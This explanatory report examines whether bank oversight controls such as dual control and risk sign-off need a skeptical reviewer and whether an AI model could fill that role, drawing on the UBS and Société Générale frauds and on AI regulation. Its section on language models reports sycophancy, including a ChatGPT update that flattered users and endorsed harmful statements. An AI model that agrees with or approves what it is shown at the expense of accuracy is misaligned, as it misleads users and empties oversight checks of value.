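# Do human oversight controls depend on a skeptical reviewer, and can an AI model fill that role?

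## What do dual control, risk sign-off and desk supervision ask of a reviewer?

Unauthorized trading occurs when a bank employee trades outside the limits or mandate the bank has set, usually hiding the trades behind false records. It is rare but can be very expensive. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the French bank's internal inspection report, put the cost of one trader's fraud at €4.9 billion. Three years later, a trader in the London branch of the Swiss bank UBS lost $2.3 billion. That loss led to the penalty in the *Final Notice* (2012) issued by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator.

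Banks guard against such losses largely by having a reviewer check what a preparer proposes or records before it stands. Dual control requires a second person to approve an action before it takes effect; bankers also call it the four-eyes principle or maker-checker. Independent risk sign-off requires approval of a position, limit, valuation or risk model from staff who do not report to the business that wants it. Desk supervision is a trading manager's daily duty to understand and question what the desk's traders do. Each control gives the reviewer a chance to object. Whether that reviewer must be inclined to doubt, and whether an AI model could do the job, depends on what the reviewer sees and can stop.

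### One trade, from order to settlement

The Federal Reserve's *Trading and Capital-Markets Activities Manual* gives an old but clear account of the steps in a trade. The US central bank wrote it for bank examiners and last updated it in July 2011. Its trading chapters, including *Overview of Risk Management in Trading Activities*, date from February 1998. Screens have since replaced most of the taped telephone lines and handwritten tickets these chapters describe, but the division of labor has lasted.

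In a hypothetical deal, a trader buys €10 million from another bank at $1.10 per euro, for settlement in two business days. She works in the front office, the part of her bank that trades. She may be responding to a customer's order or acting on her own view of the market. She asks one or more dealers for a two-sided quote, which gives both their buying and selling prices, without revealing which side she wants. Before closing, she should check that the deal fits within her trading limit and the bank's credit line for the other party. Nobody else has to look at the deal at that point. The exchange takes seconds and leaves her bank owing $11 million.

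Most of the checking happens after the bank has committed itself to the trade. The trader records the date, time, counterparty, amount, price and settlement date on a ticket, which goes to the back office, the staff who confirm and settle trades. Dual control first applies here, because someone other than the trader must verify the ticket before the bank's system accepts it as final. The back office then sends the other bank a confirmation, a record of the agreed terms, and compares it with the one the other bank sends back. Dual control is used again on the settlement date, when one employee prepares the payment and a second checks it against the contract and releases it. Reviewers at these stages see a ticket, a confirmation or a payment instruction, and they can reject the record or hold the money but cannot undo the purchase.

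Many banks also have a middle office, which records and checks trades and results. However a bank divides the work, the Federal Reserve wants traders kept from signing confirmations, reconciling records, clearing transactions and paying out margin (the deposits that brokers and exchanges require against possible losses). The manual gives an example of why. A trader makes a deal, mails the confirmation and destroys the bank's copies. If the other bank's confirmation comes back addressed to him, he destroys that too, and his bank holds a position that nobody else there knows about. If the confirmation goes to an independent department, the clerks there uncover the fraud immediately, without having to be suspicious, because they look for the ticket that should match it.

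When a trader has made up a trade, by contrast, no confirmation arrives, and someone has to decide whether the confirmation is late or never coming. Examiners look for trades still unconfirmed after 15 days, though in some markets a much shorter delay is a cause for concern.

### Limits, breaks and daily profit

A position limit caps how much risk a trader or desk may hold. The UBS desk that lost the $2.3 billion had limits of $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day. UBS measured both in net delta, which is roughly the amount of the underlying shares or index that would gain or lose as much as all the desk's positions combined, after offsetting purchases against sales. Staff independent of trading should monitor exposures against such limits. The Federal Reserve's guidance allows a trader to exceed a limit, but the trader must first get at least oral approval from senior management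 outside the trading area, and the bank should keep a written approval on file.

Independent risk sign-off is most useful here because the reviewer sees the exposure and the request before the bank takes the extra risk, and can say no. New products need the same kind of approval. In general, a bank should not trade one until risk management, legal, accounting, audit and the other departments concerned understand it.

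Reconciliation is the comparison of two records that should agree, such as the trader's position sheet and the bank's general ledger, or the ledger and a broker's statement. A mismatch is called a break. If the trader in the example types €100 million instead of €10 million, the other bank's confirmation will produce a break. Many other honest mistakes and delays also produce breaks. The person who reconciles the records should not have entered the data. The Federal Reserve also wants every discrepancy logged and a senior operations officer to read the log regularly.

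Control staff also check the daily profit and loss. If the euro closes at $1.09, the position has lost $100,000, and they should calculate that loss using prices that did not come from the trader. Euro prices are easy to find, but an option built to one customer's order may have no market price. Its value then comes from a model whose inputs, above all the assumed volatility of the underlying price, can be wrong or manipulated. Someone must also check whether the result follows from the known position and the market's move. If the desk reports a gain on a day when its only recorded position lost $100,000, the records are missing something. At UBS, Product Control, a unit of the Finance Division, was responsible for understanding and validating the profit and loss. A profit can be as much of a warning as a loss. The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026), guidance from the international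 committee of bank supervisors, lists traditional controls, including monitoring for supposedly low-risk, low-margin trading that earns unusually high returns.

The trading manager sees more of the desk than anyone else, including the positions, the results, the list of trades and the traders themselves. A manager can demand an explanation, order a trader to close a position or take the trader off the desk. Société Générale's inspectors reduced the control side of the job to two tasks, comparing the desk's net position with its limit and regularly reading the profit explanation and the database of the day's trades. Checking the net position could not expose the bank's trader, because his fictitious trades canceled out his real ones in the net figure. Reading the profit explanation and the trades takes longer and requires the manager to know what each trader is supposed to be doing.

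Banks arrange all these reviewers in three lines of defense. In the Basel Committee's description, the first line is the management of the business unit, which identifies its own risks and runs controls over them. The second is an independent risk function, which forms its own view of those risks and controls and challenges the business. The third is independent assurance, typically internal audit, which examines whether the other two work and whether the second is independent. At UBS, according to the FSA, the first line was desk supervision and the Operations Division, which verified and settled trades. The second was Finance, Risk and Compliance, and the third was Group Internal Audit. A clerk matching confirmations could therefore belong to the first line without being a trader or working for one.

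### Matching records and judging explanations

Much of this work is mechanical checking, such as whether two documents show the same amount, a position is under its limit, a price falls within the day's trading range, or the ticket numbers run without a gap. Ordinary software can do all of these checks, probably better than a tired clerk, and skepticism adds nothing to them.

The reviewer has to use judgment when records don't match. Suppose no confirmation has arrived for a €10 million sale, and the trader says the other bank's office is closed for a holiday and the paperwork will come on Thursday. The reviewer can't tell from the two records whether that is true. They can accept the explanation and close the break, or they can challenge it, which means questioning the claim, asking for evidence and refusing approval until it arrives. For example, they could telephone the other bank on a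 number the trader did not supply, or check whether the same trader gave the same reason last week. Challenging an explanation takes time and uses up some goodwill, and usually the explanation will turn out to be true. The FSA reported that UBS's Operations Division had a culture of helping traders to clear breaks on the basis of the traders' own explanations.

The order in which a reviewer looks at things also matters. A controller makes an independent check by finding a market price before looking at the trader's figure. Starting from the trader's figure and asking whether it seems reasonable makes the check a primed one, because the controller already has an answer to agree with.

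Banks can adopt rules that require less judgment from a reviewer. If a break can't be closed without a document from the counterparty, the reviewer can match records instead of deciding whether to believe an explanation. The Federal Reserve and the Basel Committee both list two consecutive weeks of compulsory vacation among controls. During those weeks a colleague handles the trader's book, whether or not anyone distrusts the trader. But such rules have exceptions. Traders can exceed limits with permission, and a trade at a price away from the market can stand if its justification is in the log. Someone has to rule on these exceptions and know enough to recognize a bad justification. The Federal Reserve therefore warns against a bank in which only the traders can evaluate market risk, and tells examiners to look for pay arrangements that might compromise the risk staff.

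### What an approval is worth

Two numbers describe a reviewer's record. The catch rate is the share of bad items the reviewer objects to, and the false alarm rate is the share of good items the reviewer objects to. Both are needed because a reviewer could catch every bad item by objecting to everything, or avoid all false alarms by approving everything.

What the bank wants to know is how likely an approved item is to be bad. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer. If *p* is the share of bad items before review, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

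share of bad items among those approved = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose two invented reviewers each check 10,000 items, 100 of which are bad. The first catches 80% of the bad items and wrongly objects to 5% of the good ones. The second catches 25% and wrongly objects to 4%. They would produce the following results.

| | Bad items stopped | Bad items approved | Good items stopped | Bad share of approved items |
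|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00% |
| Catches 80%, false alarms 5% | 80 | 20 | 495 | 0.21% |
| Catches 25%, false alarms 4% | 25 | 75 | 396 | 0.78% |

Approval by the first reviewer cuts the risk by about four fifths, while approval by the second cuts it by less than a quarter. The second reviewer's approval is little better than no review, even though it adds a second signature to the file. If a reviewer's catch rate equals their false alarm rate, their approval provides no information, however many objections they raise.

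To a manager who only counts rejections, both reviewers would seem to be doing their job, since the first objects to 575 items and the second to 421. To tell them apart, the bank has to know which items were really bad, and it discovers a well-hidden fraud late or not at all. The first reviewer is the good one, but 495 of those 575 objections, about 86%, are mistaken. The traders will remember them, and a reviewer might gradually become more willing to accept explanations.

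The arithmetic treats each item as independent, but the items in a fraud are not. A trader hiding a position may need many false records to pass review. If the chances were independent, five bad items would all get past the first reviewer about 3 times in 10,000 and past the second about 24 times in 100. In practice, a reviewer who has believed a story once will tend to believe it again, and the preparer learns which stories work, so both figures are probably too low.

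### Language models and agreeableness

A language model is a program that developers train on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write replies piece by piece. Developers then train it further on people's ratings and comparisons of replies, making highly rated kinds of reply more likely. If people prefer to hear that they are right, the model can become sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or please the person it serves at the expense of accuracy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites research by the AI company Anthropic in which preference models, programs that stand in for human raters during training, often favored a well-written sycophantic answer over a more accurate one. The brief also describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, for which its maker, OpenAI, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. The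 updated model flattered users and endorsed harmful and delusional statements. Expert testers had said beforehand that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users who had tried it reacted well, then withdrew it four days later.

An AI agent is a model that plans and takes actions through software tools. In a bank's operations department, an agent with the right access could look up a trade, write to the trader about a break, read the reply and close the break. An agreeable model, meaning one that approves most of what it is shown, would have a low catch rate, like the second reviewer in the table. Sycophancy is one possible cause, but a model that fails to notice the error would approve the same bad trade.

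## Do the rules require a reviewer who challenges, and may it be a model?

An agreeable model could give the second approval that dual control requires, and a bank's records would look complete. Whether the bank had complied would depend on which rules applied. Some require only a second person's approval, while others require that person to question the preparer's account. Regulators wrote most of these rules before a language model could do either.

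### Rules that a second approval satisfies

The Federal Reserve's trading manual sets no standard for the reviewer's attitude in dual control. Examiners look for the separation of duties described earlier. A log with two different user names is good evidence of that separation, but it doesn't show whether the second user read the ticket before approving it.

The main American rule on supervising securities staff is Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers and dealers, including those that banks own. The rule would not cover the bank's euro purchase in the earlier example, but it would cover a share-trading desk at a bank's American brokerage firm. Each firm must have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules. A registered principal, a supervisor who has qualified for the role, must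 review the firm's securities transactions and document the review in writing. The firm may concentrate detailed review on the transactions it considers riskier. With some exceptions, mainly for small firms, supervisors may not review their own work or report to the people they supervise.

The rule doesn't mention skepticism, but American regulators have long treated some skepticism as part of reasonable supervision. In 1992 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported on Salomon Brothers, where senior executives learned that a trader had submitted a false bid in a Treasury auction and took no effective action for months. The SEC concluded that supervisors who see signs of irregularity must follow up and cannot simply rely on what employees tell them. On this view, a supervisor may trust the desk at first but must challenge it once a warning sign appears. A principal who let a model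 close suspicious breaks on the traders' word would have trouble meeting that duty.

### Texts that require challenge

In March 2008, two months after Société Générale disclosed its loss, the FSA devoted part of issue 25 of its newsletter *Market Watch* to the lessons for other firms. One lesson concerned challenge within control functions, meaning whether the staff who check traders also question them. The FSA's binding requirement was much broader. A firm had to take reasonable care to organize and control its affairs responsibly and effectively, with adequate risk management systems. The newsletter couldn't create a rule, but it showed banks what the FSA would look for, and UBS reviewed its own controls in response.

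In October 2010, the Committee of European Banking Supervisors, the predecessor of the European Banking Authority, issued more detailed guidelines on managing operational risk in market-related activities, which cover trading desks and the staff who check them. Under one principle, senior management should ensure that they and their control staff have the understanding, skill, authority and incentive to challenge traders effectively. The committee thus expected banks to equip people to challenge traders rather than rely on staff being naturally suspicious.

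In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency took a similar approach to quantitative models. Their joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 11-7, made "effective challenge" a guiding principle. Here a "model" is a quantitative method, such as the formula that values a customer's option, and the reviewer's job is to find its limitations and get them corrected. The agencies wrote that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are stronger when the reviewer is separate from the people who built the model, and when pay and corporate culture support criticism.

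The ingredients are close to those in the two texts on the subject from 2026, which come up below.

| Text | Ability | Power | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| European guidelines, 2010 | Understanding and skill | Authority | Incentive |
| SR 11-7, 2011 | Competence | Influence | Incentives |
| SR 26-2, 2026 | Expertise | Standing and influence | Independence |
| Financial Stability Board draft, 2026 | Ability | Authority | Incentive |

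A bank can test whether a language model has the ability, and it can give the model power by programming its payment system to hold a transaction until the model approves. Motive is harder to apply to a model. A model has no bonus to protect and no career that an angry trader could damage, so some of the usual reasons for going along with the trading desk don't apply. But if training has made the model sycophantic, it could go along about as readily as a person would. None of the four texts explains what incentives or independence would mean for a model reviewer.

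### Professional skepticism in auditing

Auditing standards are the clearest example of rules that require skepticism. International Standard on Auditing 200 requires auditors to plan and perform an audit with professional skepticism, which it defines as an attitude that includes a questioning mind, alertness to signs of misstatement through error or fraud, and a critical assessment of evidence. American standards for auditing public companies contain a similar duty, under which an auditor should not accept less than persuasive evidence just because they believe the managers are honest.

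Nobody can inspect an attitude directly, so the international standards also require procedures that put it into practice. When auditors ask a client's bank or trading partner to confirm a balance, they must keep control of the request, including choosing whom to ask and sending it. If no answer comes, they must look for other evidence. They must also get written assurances from management, but these aren't sufficient evidence on their own for anything they cover. Even a trusting auditor who followed these procedures could not settle the missing €10 million confirmation by taking the trader's word that the other bank was on holiday.

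Within the bank, internal auditors, the third line of defense, must also exercise professional skepticism under the Global Internal Audit Standards, which the Institute of Internal Auditors brought into effect in January 2025. But they mostly examine samples of past activity. The clerk who verifies a ticket and the controller who signs off the daily profit see each item much sooner, and these standards do not apply to them.

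### What American regulators changed in 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter of April 17, replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2. The two agencies that issued SR 11-7 issued the new guidance with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and they consider it most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

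The revised guidance keeps the concept of effective challenge. The agencies describe it as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate model risk and bring about changes, from a model's development through its monitoring in use. These experts need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get changes made. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new guidance, also found that the concept generally carries over, in a shorter document with less detail on how banks should do the work.

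The definition no longer mentions incentives, though. The agencies now cite misaligned incentives between a model's developers and its validators elsewhere, as an example of a conflict of interest. They also write that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review rather than on how a bank organizes its risk function. That is reasonable, since a separate department can rubber-stamp a model too, but it may also make it easier for a bank to move its validators closer to the business, where they have more to lose by objecting.

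The guidance has little force of its own. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies state that failing to comply with it will not lead to supervisory criticism, though they can still act against violations of law or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving." Suppose a bank asks a language model to check the formula that values its customers' options. The guidance covers the formula, so the bank should arrange effective challenge of it, which the agencies write is performed by "individuals." But the language model is excluded, so SR 26-2 has no instructions for validating it. A language model that approves trades or closes breaks is excluded too. The agencies also leave simple rule-based software, such as a program that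 matches confirmations, out of their definition of a model.

The same footnote directs banks to use their existing risk management and governance practices to determine the controls for any tool the guidance leaves out. American Banker's opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* therefore argues that existing expectations about risk management still apply. That reading fits the text better than the idea that banks may do as they please. But a general expectation of sound governance gives an examiner much less to cite than a stated test for the AI reviewer would. As of July 9, 2026, the agencies had planned but not yet issued a joint request for information on generative and agentic AI, according to the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). That request would be an early step toward such a test.

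### The Financial Stability Board on AI agents

International advice does cover AI agents. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard setters. It published the consultation draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on June 10 and the final report on October 15. Both versions contain 12 voluntary practices, including one on human oversight.

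In the draft, the FSB wrote that oversight is meaningful when humans have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene," and contrasted this with box-ticking. It suggested that staff be able to assess a system's outputs and understand its limits, that people other than its designers monitor it after deployment, and that performance measures reward the quality of oversight decisions. The last measure is meant to counter automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

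In the draft, the FSB also told firms to check for rubber-stamping by investigating cases where humans consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. This check would expose a reviewer who approves everything. It would be much less useful against one who objects to the wrong things, because that reviewer's approval rate can be close to a good reviewer's, as in the earlier invented example. Firms could run the same check on a model that reviews an agent's work, although the FSB proposed it only for humans.

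For agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money, the draft listed these controls:

- human approval or dual authorization for transactions above a certain value;
- no direct access to payment systems, so that a human has to carry out the payment;
- an audit trail of the agent's transactions.

In the first item, the FSB named dual authorization as an alternative to human approval and did not specify that both authorizers must be people. A bank could read this as allowing one agent to propose a payment and a second to authorize it. The restriction on payment systems is evidence against that reading, since a human would still have to release the money, but a person who only carries out what two agents have agreed may not be reviewing anything.

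Elsewhere in the draft, the FSB accepted AI as a monitor. It distinguished a "human-in-the-loop," who approves every decision, from a "human-on-the-loop," who steps in periodically or when needed. Under "AI-in-the-loop," AI helps with the monitoring, for example by raising alerts that people respond to. The FSB thought firms might need this as they use more AI, and that machines may have to do some of the active monitoring, while firms and individuals remain accountable.

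*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) considered overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, some securities regulators were experimenting with having one AI assess another, which the International Organization of Securities Commissions calls "AI as a judge."

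The final FSB text is stricter about agents than the draft. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the FSB's call for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses. Under the final text, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The draft gave human approval for high-risk actions as one example of a limit a firm might place on an agent. The FSB attributed the change to comments on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the particular risks and controls that agents involve.

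The final text also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms adapt human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees." Instead, it has firms recognize that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This change bears on dual control, although the FSB did not make that connection. It is natural to count an agent as the second person if it is a kind of employee, but if it may fail in ways a colleague would not, a bank has to justify the agent's role in the control separately. The practices remain flexible, and DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) notes that smaller firms and lower-risk uses may need less.

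### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and Article 14 requires human oversight of the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act therefore requires overseers to be able to object, but it doesn't require them to be inclined to do so.

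One paragraph of Article 14 contains a true four-eyes rule. If a remote biometric identification system matches someone's face, for example, the user may not act on the match until at least two natural persons have separately verified and confirmed it. "Natural persons" is the legal term for human beings, so a model cannot fill either role. There is an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may treat the requirement as disproportionate. Even this rule doesn't guarantee an independent check in the sense used here, because both people start from the match the system proposed and may each be making a primed check.

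Most checks on trading fall outside the article. The high-risk list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, but not systems that approve trades or reconcile records. A system that monitors and evaluates individual traders' behavior might qualify under a separate entry on managing workers. The duties were originally due to apply to the listed uses on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the duties to December 2, 2027 for those uses, and to August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

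### Where a model could sign

The texts differ on whether the reviewer must be human, whether the reviewer must challenge, and whether anyone can enforce the answer.

| Text | Legal force | Human reviewer | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve manual on dual control | Guidance for examiners | Assumed | Not required |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Binding on brokers and dealers | Required | Required once warning signs appear |
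| *Market Watch* 25 | Newsletter, 2008 | Assumed | Expected |
| European guidelines, 2010 | Supervisory guidance | Assumed | Expected |
| Auditing standards | Binding on auditors | Required | Required |
| Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 | Guidance without penalty | "Individuals" | Expected, for quantitative models |
| FSB practices | Voluntary | Expected at risk-based triggers | Ability and incentive to intervene, in the draft |
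| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, dates postponed | Required for high-risk systems | Power to override required |

Only the auditing standards clearly require both a human and a skeptical attitude from the start. FINRA's rule requires a human to be responsible for the review but allows the firm to use software to help. FINRA reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A model could therefore sort the day's trades and flag unusual ones, as long as a registered principal remains responsible for the review and follows up on the flags.

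The older banking texts assume a human reviewer because they were written with no other kind in mind. A bank could argue that a model with its own login, working separately from the trader, fulfills the purpose of dual control. A supervisor could reply that "a second person" means a human. None of these texts settles the question for ordinary work such as verifying a currency ticket or closing a break. Those that call for challenge from the staff who do this work are guidance rather than rules.

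## What did Société Générale's checkers do with 74 alerts?

Société Générale's control staff mostly followed their procedures in 2007, while trader Jérôme Kerviel's hidden bets grew to €30 billion. Kerviel worked in Paris on a desk that dealt in turbo warrants, options that end early if the price of a share or index reaches a set barrier. His job was to quote prices to customers, hedge what he sold them and, from July 2007, profit from warrants that competitors had mispriced. None of this required large bets on whether the market would rise or fall, and the whole desk had a net position limit of €125 million.

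Société Générale's inspectors traced his first significant bet to July 2005, when he held about €10 million of shares in the insurer Allianz. By 2007 he was using futures, exchange-traded contracts to buy or sell at an agreed price on a later date. At the end of October he held a €30 billion bet on a fall in share indexes, and he finished the year with a secret profit of about €1.5 billion. He then bet on a rise, buying €49 billion of index futures between January 2 and 18, 2008. The bank discovered the position that weekend and sold it over the next three days, losing €6.4 billion. Subtracting the 2007 profit gives the loss of €4.9 billion.

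### How Kerviel hid the positions

If Kerviel bought €1 billion of futures on the DAX, the main German share index, he could record a fake sale of the same size. The desk's recorded net position would return to roughly zero, and a false loss would offset any gain on the real contracts. The inspectors found 947 false trades of this type.

A false trade has no counterparty to confirm it, so Kerviel chose trades that the bank would not try to confirm for some time. Some had settlement dates weeks away, and market practice was to confirm those only a few days beforehand. Others named a subsidiary, Click Options, as the other party. The bank did not confirm trades within the group and compared the two companies' books only once a month. A third group listed the counterparty as "pending" or left it blank, so those trades counted in the front office's risk figures but never reached the back office.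 Before a check came due, he canceled the trade and entered a new one.

He entered 115 pairs of false trades at different prices to hide profits he had already taken. On March 1, 2007, for example, he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in the company SolarWorld at €63 and selling the same number at €53. The pair left his position unchanged and created a false loss of €22.7 million. He also used at least nine false provisions. Provisions are valuation adjustments that trading assistants normally made and control staff checked only at the end of the month. The last false provision, in January 2008, hid almost €1.5 billion. When staff questioned him, he lied, and seven times he supported the lie with a forged email.

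### 74 alerts and three broken procedures

The inspectors defined an alert as any email exchange about Kerviel's trades that involved control staff and revealed an anomaly. They found 74, dating from June 2006 to January 2008. They judged that 39 were directly linked to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and could not establish a link for the other 10. Grouping the alerts by control shows how differently the controls performed.

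| Control | Alerts | Direct link | What staff did, according to the inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market risk monitoring | 25 | 2 | Blamed recurring recording problems, notified Kerviel and his managers, and made sure the figure returned to normal |
| Monthly comparison of trading and accounting results | 13 | 12 | Did not verify his statements or corrections, even improbable ones |
| Matching of front and back office systems | 10 | 9 | Did not verify his statements or tell their superiors |
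| Review of accounting balances | 7 | 0 | Checked only that management data explained the balances |
| Checks on trade entries | 6 | 3 | Did not verify his statements or tell their superiors |
| Reconciliation with Click Options | 5 | 5 | Accepted that someone had entered the wrong counterparty |
| Settlement and clearing | 4 | 4 | Accepted corrections and emails without proof |
| Counterparty risk | 2 | 2 | Passed on the alert, but did not try to understand the reply |
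| Brokers' commissions | 1 | 1 | Checked that the fees matched the invoices |
| Regulatory capital | 1 | 1 | Kept asking, which exposed the fraud |

The inspectors identified only three cases in which staff had failed to follow a procedure. For almost every group, they wrote that staff had done what the procedure required but had taken no initiative beyond it. Under the procedures, staff had to clear anomalies, and Kerviel made that easy. If a trade didn't match, he offered to cancel or change it, which removed the mismatch.

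Press counts of the alerts differ. Slate.fr's *“We accuse Société Générale…” of letting Kerviel off the hook* gives 75, the total from a table in the inspectors' interim findings, which are attached to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008). The inspectors revised several entries before May. FX Markets' *Kerviel acted alone* gives 93, which matches neither the interim table nor the revised one.

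The alerts, whatever their exact number, look much more obvious in a single table than they did at the time. They reached different departments over 19 months, and none saw more than a fraction of them. After the fraud, the inspectors searched the bank's other trading desks for the same techniques and warning signs, including traders with a concentration of alerts. They picked out 315 people to examine and found that none had used Kerviel's methods. A checker who suspected every trader with a similar profile would have been wrong hundreds of times.

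### The €95 million gap

Each month the bank compared the trading desk's results with the accounting department's, and staff had to explain any difference. In April 2007 a member of the operations staff found an unexplained difference of €95 million. Three false trades in DAX futures with a "pending" counterparty accounted for €88 million of it, and a false trade with Click Options accounted for another €6 million.

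An accountant, whom the inspectors call agent 7, exchanged many emails about the gap and asked the front office for proof. The accounts committee heard about the odd entries, and Kerviel justified them by pointing to warrants that had reached their barrier. Middle Office staff also told the head of Kerviel's department, Delta One, and that manager's superior about the entries. Neither manager reacted, though the inspectors found Kerviel's explanations incoherent.

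In May, Kerviel forwarded two forged emails to agent 29, another employee working on the comparison. One seemed to come from a bank and fitted his story, describing settlement problems in March and April with products that had reached their barrier. Agent 29 still raised the problem again that month, this time mentioning a discrepancy involving 74,000 DAX futures. Those futures would be worth nearly €15 billion at the value per contract that the inspectors used for a later trade. Agent 7 asked further questions, which the inspectors called pertinent, and in June a third employee, agent 12, emailed Kerviel to ask for an explanation.

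These employees began to challenge Kerviel but never insisted on evidence from anyone else. Contacting the supposed sender of either email would probably have been enough.

The reconciliations with Click Options went worse, although the amounts were larger. Accountants found a difference of €7 million between the two companies' earnings in January and again in April, then €242 million in May, and two differences of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion in June. Each time, they asked Operations, as their procedure required, and Operations said the cause was a wrong counterparty. They didn't tell their superiors, because no procedure required it. If a rule had required them to report every difference above, say, €100 million to a senior manager, they wouldn't have had to decide whether to report it, but the manager would still have had to doubt the explanation.

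### Eight trades in January 2008

On December 31, 2007, Kerviel had eight large false trades on the books with Click Options as the counterparty. In early January he changed the counterparty to an outside firm. The inspectors withheld its name, but the charges set out by the Paris appeal court (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2012) identify it as Baader, a German broker. The change made the trades visible to the staff who monitored how much the bank could lose if a counterparty failed.

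On January 7 the risk staff's system showed an exposure to Baader so high that they suspected an error. The next day agent 3, in a front office support team, asked Kerviel to explain. He replied that the trades represented "the give up of puts made late" and that he would rebook them. Agent 3 later admitted not having understood this. On January 9 a colleague, agent 4, twice asked Kerviel to fix the problem, and that evening Kerviel canceled the trades. The alert disappeared from the risk staff's screen, agent 4 reported the problem solved, and the risk staff closed the alert. A bank could now give the task of closing such alerts to an AI agent.

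But on January 8 the back office had already sent a copy of its records to the accounting department, to calculate how much capital regulators required the bank to hold. Kerviel could not cancel trades in that copy. On January 15 the calculation showed about €3 billion of additional risk-weighted assets, on which the capital requirement depends. Agent 6, who had run the calculation, asked agent 3 about the eight trades. Agent 3 replied that they no longer existed and forwarded Kerviel's emails. Agent 6 then asked Kerviel how he had replaced the trades, did not understand his answer either, and told a manager.

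Agents 3 and 6 both received an explanation that made no sense to them, but only agent 6 pursued it. Agent 6 may have been more skeptical, but the two were also in different positions. Agent 3's problem disappeared with the trades, while agent 6 was left with a number that would cost the bank capital.

Even then the fraud nearly went undetected. Kerviel said that another accounting team had approved his entries, but agent 12 checked and found no trace of any approval. Agent 12 asked Operations to investigate the "hyper significant values" and was told that everything was fine. Later that day the Middle Office reported that it had received confirmations for the trades, but Kerviel had forged them. One control was now relying on another's approval, and agent 12 afterwards described the request to investigate as "an excess of zealousness," because the Middle Office had already done the checking.

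At a meeting on January 17, Kerviel changed his story and said the real counterparty was another bank, which the court's list of forged emails identifies as Deutsche Bank. The staff asked for a signed contract. On Friday, agent 23, who worked in the front office, noticed how large the trades were and how strange it was for a broker to be the counterparty, and pressed Kerviel about them at his desk. Kerviel produced another forged email. At a meeting that evening, a colleague suggested telephoning his own contact at the other bank on Saturday, and that call revealed that the trades did not exist. According to the interim findings, the colleague knew the contact personally, so he did not have to rely on any name, number or document from Kerviel.

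### The assistant and the managers

Kerviel's trading assistant recorded trades and made the first checks on Kerviel's results and positions. The assistant belonged to the operations division, so he was formally independent of the traders. In July 2007 the Middle Office asked him about a discrepancy in the monthly comparison. He asked Kerviel and passed the answer back unchanged, so the Middle Office received the trader's own account from someone who appeared to be a separate source.

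The inspectors suspected that the assistant had colluded with Kerviel. He had entered almost 15% of the false trades, and seven provisions of more than €50 million each, when provisions rarely exceeded €1 million. On December 31, 2007, he sent Kerviel an email with the figure €1,464,129,513 in the subject line, close to the hidden profit the inspectors later calculated. The inspectors called this evidence "indications of internal collusion," though in February they had found no sign of it. The criminal investigation prevented them from questioning the assistant, so they left the matter to the courts. Kerviel was the only defendant at the trial, and the suspicion remains unproven.

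The control was weak whether or not the assistant knew about the fraud, because an honest assistant who repeated whatever Kerviel told him would have been no better a check than a complicit one. The Commission bancaire, then France's banking regulator, found that the trading assistants in practice lacked the independence they needed from the traders (decision of July 3, 2008, printed in the *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire*, 2008).

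Desk supervision was weaker still. Kerviel's first manager noticed the uncovered Allianz position in 2005 and reprimanded him informally, but missed the false trades hiding it. The manager also tolerated same-day bets that Kerviel's job gave him no reason to make. The manager resigned in January 2007, and the desk had no manager from January 12 to April 1. The most senior trader approved most of the monthly results but didn't have any real control over the desk, and in March Kerviel approved the results of his own main trading account. His hidden position in futures grew from about €850 million in late January to €5.5 billion by the end of March.

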